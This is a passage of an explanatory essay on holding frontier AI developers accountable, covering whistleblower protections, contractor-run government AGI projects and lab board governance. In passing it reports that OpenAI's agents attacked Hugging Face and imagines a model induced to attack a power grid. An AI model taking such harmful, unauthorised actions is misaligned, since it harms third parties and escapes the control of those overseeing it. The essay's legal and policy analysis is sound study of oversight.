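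Egan wasn't a whistleblower, but in 2000 an appeals court applied the same rule to a State Department employee who said the department had suspended his clearance because of his disclosures. So even at an agency that the 1989 act covers, the board could help the engineer if her managers demoted her, but not if they revoked her clearance and then dismissed her for lacking one.

The 2014 law does forbid agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but the engineer would have to appeal first within the agency and then to inspectors general. According to DeVine, the agency wins if it shows that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. Without a clearance, she couldn't do classified work for contractors either. If the government had taken over all frontier AI development, she might have to leave the field.

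### Telling a reporter about classified results

None of these protections applies if the engineer gives the classified results to a journalist. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it, and courts haven't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. In 2018 a court sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to 63 months for sending a news site a single report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems.

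Going through official channels first might not protect the engineer. Thomas Drake, an executive at the National Security Agency, told congressional staff and Pentagon investigators that the agency was wasting money on a surveillance program. He later talked to a reporter, though he said he gave her nothing classified. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

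There are good reasons to punish some leaks. A detailed account of how the engineer got the model to attack a power grid could help someone else do the same. But if the fact that managers had hidden a failed test is also national defense information, she could go to prison for revealing that alone.

### Reporting inside a private lab

At a private lab, the engineer could probably describe the hidden result to a reporter without committing a crime. Federal law punishes theft of trade secrets mainly when the thief intends someone other than the owner to benefit economically. Her employer could still fire her and sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Her legal protection is less clear if she goes to the government instead, because several laws each cover part of the problem.

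| Law | What she can report | Whom she can tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Violations of law | Government agencies and managers |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities and managers |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Certain kinds of fraud and violations of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress and managers |
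| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Her employer, regulators and sometimes the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Violations of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

The general California law protects her only if she reasonably believes that the lab is breaking a law, and often no law requires a lab to hold back a dangerous model. Bullock and Arnold argue that a creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that it is highly uncertain whether hiding the result beforehand is illegal. Federal law also gives her immunity for revealing trade secrets if she tells an official in confidence in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention dangers that break no law.

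SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, closes part of the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would cover the engineer but perhaps not a colleague who came across the result while fixing a server. Large labs must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally. An employee who sues over retaliation can ask a judge to stop it while the case continues, and she can recover legal fees if she wins.

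But the danger must be catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) summarizes this as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. That is far below $1 billion, so the engineer would need to argue that losing the infrastructure would kill or injure more than 50 people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did much less harm, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government about them beforehand.

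The securities laws are a bad fit because they are about deceiving investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies with AI products. If such a company told shareholders that its model had passed every safety test when it hadn't, the engineer could report the lie. She would have a much weaker claim if the company had said nothing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers employees of privately held companies who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it provides for rewards. The commission has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012, which gives employees a strong incentive to report fraud, but not to report a dangerous model if nobody has lied to investors about it.

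Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring the engineer's result could be a breach. The directive also lets her go public if regulators don't act in time or if the danger is imminent. An engineer at a lab's Paris office could use these rights, but one in San Francisco probably couldn't use them against her American employer. The directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so it would do little to protect staff at a secret European project.

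### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced with two other Republican senators and three Democrats, would protect current and former employees and contractors. The engineer could go to any member of Congress, which she couldn't do from an intelligence agency. If the lab fired her for it, she would complain to the Labor Department. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, she could ask for a jury trial in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay and her legal costs. The lab couldn't use a contract to take away these rights or force her into arbitration.

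The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that employers could use this wording as a defense. The engineer's managers did respond, but with safeguards she thought were useless. Under the current wording, she might have to argue about the quality of the safeguards before she could prove retaliation. The federal employees' law requires only that she reasonably believed there was a danger.

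Gitau and colleagues also find that the bill wouldn't cover many outside evaluators, because the labs that give them access to models don't employ them. The bill doesn't mention threats to an employee's visa. An employee who won her case would receive back pay, but it isn't clear that she would recover her unvested shares, which often make up much of an AI researcher's pay.

Proving why a company fired someone is difficult under any of these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated to the firing. She denies the discrimination. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company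 proves otherwise. This seems reasonable, since the company has most of the evidence about its own motives.

Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that the details of a whistleblower law matter a great deal. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

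The AI bill hasn't passed. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical version in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Either version would help a classified project's staff very little, because it protects only "lawful" disclosures and its definition of an employer doesn't clearly include the government.

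### Exit agreements, letters and resignations

Much of what the public knows about disagreements inside AI labs comes from people who took risks without much legal protection. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to agree never to criticize it, even using public facts, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. That spring Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's Superalignment team, also resigned and wrote publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

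In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were still unregulated. Bullock and Arnold say the dispute over exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI workers needed new protections. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter in July 2026, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September.

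A cleared employee could hardly do what Kokotajlo did, because she would sign her secrecy agreement before seeing any classified work, and it would bind her for life. The government can't lawfully use the agreement to forbid criticism in general, which makes it fairer than OpenAI's was. But many former intelligence employees have to submit their writing for review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still let the government take everything he earned from it.

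An employee with a clearance could resign, but she might not be able to explain why. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Staff inside the project could write a joint letter, but it might not reach its addressee or the public. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago signed Leo Szilard's petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached Truman. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army told him it was secret.

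The signers of the 2024 letter described general risks but didn't publish any test results. The cleared engineer can lawfully give test results to a committee that can question the project's director and try to cut his funding. If the committee takes her seriously, she might achieve more than a public letter would. If it doesn't, she can't lawfully show the evidence to anyone outside the government, while an engineer at a private lab can still tell the public what she found and risk being sued.

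## When contractors do the government's work

Most of the staff of a nationalized AGI project would probably work for contractors, as most of the people who design American nuclear weapons do. The leading AI researchers already work for companies, and the law caps ordinary civil-service pay at a little under $200,000 a year, far less than the labs offer. Aschenbrenner himself expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government.

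*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the government could centralize AGI development without buying any company. The president could use the Defense Production Act to make the labs accept contracts and to claim most of the advanced chips, so that no lab could train a frontier model outside the project. The paper notes that this may not be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

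### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

During the Manhattan Project, the University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. The Energy Department still uses this system, called government-owned, contractor-operated, at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a contractor hires the staff and manages the work. The department sets the goals, reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays it a fee, part of which usually depends on a yearly evaluation.

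In an AGI project on this pattern, the government might own the data centers and the model weights while OpenAI, or a company formed by several labs, employed the researchers. This would add a layer between voters and the researchers. The president could fire the federal official in charge of the contract, but the researchers would answer to the contractor's managers, and the official would have to use the contract to change what the researchers did.

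### Work that only officials may do

Federal policy reserves inherently governmental functions for government employees. A 1998 law defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. Congress later asked the White House for a single consistent definition, and the White House procurement office kept the 1998 wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies*. The office explained how to apply the definition in a 2011 policy letter. OPM, the federal personnel agency, lists that letter among the requirements that survived a recent rewrite of the purchasing rules.

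The policy letter gives examples of work that only government employees may do, such as commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and directing intelligence operations. For work not listed, agencies ask whether it involves the government's sovereign powers, or whether the person doing it would commit the government to one course of action when others were available. Contractors can give advice as long as an official makes the decision. But the letter warns against letting them do so much of the work that the official has no real decision left to make.

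Training an AGI system probably wouldn't count as inherently governmental, since contractors already design nuclear warheads. Testing one probably wouldn't either, since the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, who are contractor employees, assess each year whether the country's warheads are safe and reliable. The energy and defense secretaries must send those assessments to the president unchanged.

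Releasing the system or connecting it to military networks is a much stronger candidate, because whoever makes that decision accepts a risk on the public's behalf. An official would have to approve it, but if the contractor had chosen the tests, run them and written the only report, the official might have little basis for refusing.

Some training decisions also look like policy, such as which requests the model refuses and whether it obeys an unlawful order from the president. A contractor could make these decisions in a document that its engineers treat as technical, months before any official considers whether to release the model. The policy letter gives outsiders no right to sue if an agency lets this happen.

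### Supervising work the agency can't do itself

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has roughly 2,000 federal employees to oversee more than 50,000 contractor employees. A small staff can supervise a large one if it has the right expertise, but GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high-risk government activity since 1990.

In 2002 the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernize its fleet and manage much of the program. The contractors lengthened eight patrol boats, whose hulls then buckled. The Coast Guard had to scrap all eight, at a cost of nearly $100 million. In 2007 it took over managing the program, and its commandant admitted that it had relied too much on contractors.

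Sailors could see the hulls buckling, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model might appear only in a situation that nobody had tested, so the agency would need staff who could design their own tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject training runs, internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people managing them. It also points out that some agencies' channels for dissent are open only to direct employees. An AGI project would have to open its channels to contractors, because they would probably be the first to notice a problem.

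### Records in the contractor's files

FOIA covers agency records, which don't always include a contractor's files. In the 1970s, a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded study of diabetes drugs conducted by private researchers. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the data weren't agency records because the government had never obtained them, though it had the right to.

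In 2007 Congress extended FOIA to records that a contractor keeps for an agency for records management. That covers a company that stores an agency's files, but it doesn't clearly cover everything a contractor creates while running a laboratory. The Energy Department goes further and will process requests for any records that a contract makes the government's property, even when the contractor has the only copy. Its contracts usually give the contractor ownership of some categories, such as personnel files.

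An AGI project's contract could determine whether a journalist had any right to request the results of a failed safety test. If the contract left the results with the company, officials could listen to a briefing, take no copies and truthfully tell the journalist that the agency had no such record. If the contract made the results government property, the journalist could request them, but the agency would probably still withhold them as classified.

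### Who can sue the contractor

John Malesko, a federal prisoner with a heart condition, was living in a halfway house that a private company ran for the government. An employee made him take the stairs instead of the elevator, and he had a heart attack. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he couldn't seek damages from the company for violating his constitutional rights. In *Minneci v. Pollard* (2012), it ruled 8–1 against a similar claim by a prisoner who said employees of a privately run federal prison had mistreated him after he injured both elbows. The Court reasoned that he could sue them for negligence under state law.

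These rulings mattered more when people had a better chance of winning constitutional damages from federal officials. Since *Egbert*, they have almost no chance, so a contractor's victims are little worse off than an official's. They may even be better off, because they can often bring a state-law claim before a jury and ask for punitive damages, neither of which federal law allows in a negligence suit against the United States. But state law, which covers injuries such as a broken elbow, usually offers no remedy when a contractor closes a chatbot account because of the user's opinions, even if a court treats that decision as state action.

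People harmed by a contractor usually can't sue the government, because the law that lets people sue over federal employees' negligence excludes contractors' negligence. The contractor may be able to argue that it only did what the government wanted.

That defense succeeded in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the military contract required. The Supreme Court decided that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

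An AI contractor might find this test hard to meet. Officials can specify how well a model should find software vulnerabilities, but neither they nor the contractor can precisely specify everything it will do. In *Boyle*'s example, an air conditioner manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature if the government specified only the cooling capacity. The requirement to warn could help the agency, since a contractor that hid a model's failed test would weaken its own defense. But a contractor could try to strengthen that defense by having officials approve the training plan and test results in great detail, whether or not they understood them.

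### The Supreme Court's decisions in 2026

Two decisions in 2026 made contractors easier to sue. GEO Group runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado, where Alejandro Menocal was detained in 2014. He sued over rules that required detainees to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and that paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO responded that the government had authorized these rules. The trial judge found that GEO had developed them itself, and GEO appealed before trial.

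In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that GEO, a government contractor, had to wait until the case was over to appeal. A contractor that obeyed lawful government instructions may have a defense to liability, but it has no immunity from being sued, so it can't immediately appeal a ruling that rejects the defense. This matters for accountability because contractors can no longer use such appeals to delay a trial. But Menocal still hadn't had a trial nearly 12 years after he sued.

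*Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, which the Supreme Court decided on April 22, 2026, arose from a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at the base. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army concluded that Fluor was primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise the man, who built the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job, and had let him walk around unescorted for nearly an hour.

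Lower courts threw out Hencely's negligence suit because Fluor was working for the military in a war zone. The Supreme Court revived it 6–3 because the government had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's alleged misconduct. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito worried that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents, and cross-examining commanders about wartime decisions. Such documents and testimony might help establish who was responsible for an AGI accident, though the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege.

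Congress could block these suits. The majority in *Hencely* cites a law that protects contractors in the atomic weapons testing program by requiring people to sue the government instead. People who lived downwind of the Nevada tests had already sued the government, and they lost in 1987 because it is immune from suits over officials' policy judgments. If Congress gave AGI contractors the same protection, people harmed by them could lose for the same reason.

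*Hencely* also confirms that states can regulate federal contractors like any other company unless Congress says otherwise. California could therefore try to enforce its frontier AI law against a contractor working from its own offices, but it would have more difficulty at a government-owned site. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that states can't directly regulate a federal facility without clear permission from Congress, even if a contractor runs it.

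### Rocky Flats

On June 6, 1989, about 75 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Rockwell International had run it since 1975. The search relied partly on information from Jim Stone, an engineer who had warned Rockwell in 1982 that its planned method for turning toxic sludge into solid blocks wouldn't work. Rockwell used the method anyway, and some of the blocks later fell apart.

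In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury had wanted to indict people at both Rockwell and the Energy Department. The department itself couldn't be a defendant, so in this respect using a contractor made the plant more accountable by giving prosecutors a company they could convict.

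The contract had done much less. Part of Rockwell's fee depended on how well it protected health, safety and the environment, and the Energy Department kept paying that part. A jury later found that Rockwell had obtained some of this money by making false claims, and the courts ordered it to pay about $4.2 million, three times the government's loss. The department had written a financial penalty into the contract but didn't know enough about the waste to apply it.

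Thousands of nearby property owners sued in 1990 over plutonium contamination. In 2016 Rockwell's successor and Dow Chemical, which ran the plant before Rockwell, agreed to pay them $375 million. The Energy Department had promised to indemnify the companies, so taxpayers were responsible for the settlement. An AGI contractor would probably ask for a similar promise, because insurers would have difficulty pricing the risk. Indemnification would help victims get paid but weaken the contractor's financial incentive to be careful.

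### CACI and Abu Ghraib

CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American personnel tortured detainees in 2003 and 2004. The Army hired them through an Interior Department contract for information technology. GAO found in 2005 that officials at both departments had supervised the arrangement so poorly that CACI took over part of the government's role in purchasing. Courts-martial convicted 11 soldiers for abuses at the prison, but prosecutors never charged a CACI employee.

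Detainees sued CACI in 2008. The first trial, in April 2024, ended with a divided jury. That November, twenty years after the abuse, a second jury found the company liable for conspiring to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded three Iraqis $42 million. Each received $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026) by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the plaintiffs.

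A federal appeals court upheld the verdict 2–1 on March 12, 2026, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. By then only two of the plaintiffs' original 20 claims remained, both under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that judges can't create new claims under that statute. It left open only claims that correspond to three eighteenth-century offenses, including piracy.

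The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' argument that CACI had behaved like pirates by committing cruel acts for profit, without a government's authorization and outside any foreign government's jurisdiction. The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, but on August 28 it reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026). It also dismissed as moot CACI's request that the United States cover anything CACI had to pay.

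According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court on November 30 to restore the verdict, and the case has had more than 25 motions to dismiss and seven appeals since 2008.

The August reversal wasn't based on CACI's status as a contractor, so it doesn't weaken *Hencely*, but it does affect foreigners. Hencely could sue under the law of South Carolina, where two Fluor subsidiaries are based. An Australian harmed by an American AGI contractor could also try a state-law claim, but she might first have to argue for years about whose law applied.

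### Whether a stricter contract would be enough

In *Outsourcing Sovereignty* (2007), the legal scholar Paul Verkuil argues that important public decisions belong to officials who have sworn an oath and answer to the public. He also thinks an agency can lose the ability to make those decisions if it contracts out too much of its expertise, even if an official still formally approves them. *Government by Contract* (2009), edited by Jody Freeman and Martha Minow, raises the concern that contracting has grown faster than the government's capacity to oversee it and lets officials avoid public scrutiny.

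Jon Michaels argues in *Constitutional Coup* (2017) that the civil service is a check on the president's appointees, because employees with job protection can object to an unlawful or reckless order. Contractors want their contracts renewed, so they have more reason to go along. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had plenty of other customers, but a company that only ran the government's AGI project wouldn't have any. But Michaels's argument depends on civil servants being hard to fire, and the Trump administration has moved to strip that protection from tens of thousands of them.

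The main reply is that a contract can be stricter than civil-service rules. Freeman herself argued in 2003 that governments could use contracts to impose public obligations on private firms. An AGI contract could require outside audits, give inspectors permanent access to the data center and let the agency remove managers or withhold the fee. A contractor that lied to get paid could owe triple damages. An agency can't usefully fine its own laboratory, since the money would only move between public accounts.

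The government has sometimes used such powers to impose penalties of a kind few civil servants face. In February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The repository closed for almost three years. The Energy Department cut the laboratory contractor's fee for that year by about 90 percent and later decided not to extend its contract.

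This is a good answer to the claim that contractors necessarily escape punishment. It is a weaker answer to Verkuil, because somebody in the agency still has to discover the violation. The failure at Los Alamos was obvious because it contaminated a repository, but Rockwell kept collecting its fees until the FBI arrived. Outsiders usually can't enforce a government contract, so if the agency ignored a breach by its AGI contractor, the people at risk would have to wait until they were injured before they could sue.

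Threatening to replace a contractor also works only if the agency has someone else to hire. When a new contractor took over Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stayed, and the University of California was a partner in both the old company and the new one. An agency whose AGI contractor had absorbed all the leading labs would have even fewer alternatives.

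## Boards, investors and customers

A government agency that can't replace its contractor has to rely partly on the contractor's own board to remove bad managers. The board matters even more at a private lab that sells mainly to the public, because no agency funds the lab or sets its contract terms.

### Whom managers answer to

Shareholders of an American company normally elect its directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, so a board could delay a dangerous model if it believed an accident would hurt the company in the long run.

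Shareholders can also sue directors for ignoring danger. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed and killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. But insurers paid the money to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf, and the passengers' families had to bring their own cases.

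OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company has to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

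Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing. At a listed company, they need to own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. A pension fund could easily qualify, but a patient whose hospital lost power in an AI-assisted cyberattack couldn't sue on this ground. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the public benefit corporation form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

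Other shareholders have little power if the founders hold shares with extra votes. In 2025, 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors have had little financial reason to refuse such shares. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with them have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

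| Lab | Legal form | Who can choose most of the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, with just over half the votes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive |
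| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive |

At Meta and xAI, the chief executive can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him, so the board is a weak forum in Bovens's sense. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at least answers to two other people. The unusual arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are meant to avoid this problem without giving control to ordinary investors.

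### Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's business was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no vote. On November 17 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

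Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

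The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run a lab without its staff. They also explained their decision badly. Employees hadn't seen Sutskever's memo accusing Altman of lying, and Sutskever joined the call for the board to resign. The board might have kept more support if it had published its evidence. A law firm later reviewed the episode and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, but OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

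A president who dismissed the director of a nationalized project could face the same revolt if the researchers had somewhere else to work. But no investor could offer to move the whole project, because the government would own the computers and the model weights.

### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop it. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October.

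The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model.

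These terms are stronger than those the public benefit form provides, and public officials can enforce them for people who own no shares. They exist because OpenAI began as a charity, so the attorneys general had no comparable power over Meta or xAI. The terms also let the Foundation share most of its directors with the company, as long as at least two stay off the company's board. Most of the people who decide whether to overrule the company could therefore be reviewing their own decisions.

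### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to give power to people with no money at stake. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three, and would receive advance notice of certain major decisions. It can now elect four of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly. They would have to persuade their elected directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors.

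The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four is known mainly for research on the dangers of AI. They might still be good at noticing when managers are evading a question, which is much of a board's job.

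Critics have long doubted that the Trust could do anything shareholders opposed. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic hadn't published. The company's charter later eased some of this concern. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* notes that changing the Trust's powers in the charter also required approval from 75 percent of the board, so directors loyal to the Trust could block a change once they held a majority.

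The listing gave Anthropic's seven co-founders voting power that competes with the Trust's. They own very roughly a tenth of the company, but they share a special class of stock with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. They would keep these votes even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees voting together can overrule the Trust. The Trust has no end date, but the founders' extra votes disappear, after a transition, once fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

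Board committees are another check, but so far a weak one. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Because the Trust controls the board, stock exchange rules don't require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee. The company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, so she helps choose candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother.

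The Trust has never publicly fought Anthropic's managers, so nobody knows whether it would win. The OpenAI directors' experience suggests that the trustees would need the support of many employees.

### Nvidia and the president

Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier labs use. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, has no special voting shares that would let him outvote other shareholders in board elections, and the board can remove him as chief executive.

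On November 17 Nvidia's chairman announced that the directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vance then pressed the directors, and many employees and investors signed a petition for his return. Six days after the announcement, the directors unanimously reinstated him. According to WPXI's *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*, Trump told CNBC that the board had decided "to do what we wanted them to do".

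The board gave a different explanation, saying in a statement quoted by CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) that it was satisfied with Huang's candor after a series of meetings. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) reports that the board also relied on assurances from senior officials that his return posed no security risk. Investigations into the affair were still under way. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 percent before the market opened that morning, erasing their losses.

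It's hard to separate the president's influence from the market's, because both favored Huang. But the directors already knew the share price had fallen when they refused on November 17, so the White House probably made a difference. It also decides which chips Nvidia can sell to China, which gave the directors a strong reason to listen to it.

A president who ran a nationalized lab could keep a favorite in charge without persuading any directors. At Nvidia, the president needed the board's agreement, and his intervention quickly became a political problem. Five Democratic senators said Americans deserved to know why he had intervened, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled Huang to testify on December 3. So although the private board didn't resist for long, it made the president's influence easier to see.

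### What customers and investors respond to

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 70 percent in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because its sales to businesses doubled, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same quarter. Some customers may have left because of the attack, and others may have been bound by contracts, but any losses were small compared with the growth.

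Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly that quarter, by 47 percent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes this mostly to customers disliking several Claude models and being impressed by OpenAI's newest one. Both companies' results fit the view that customers pay for models that do their work well. A business that buys a coding tool has little reason to pay more because the developer is careful with a different, unreleased model.

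Customers sometimes act on principle. After the Pentagon cut off Anthropic in February 2026 and OpenAI announced its own military deal, some ChatGPT users canceled in protest, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added limits on domestic surveillance. But the dispute was front-page news, and customers could download a close substitute for free.

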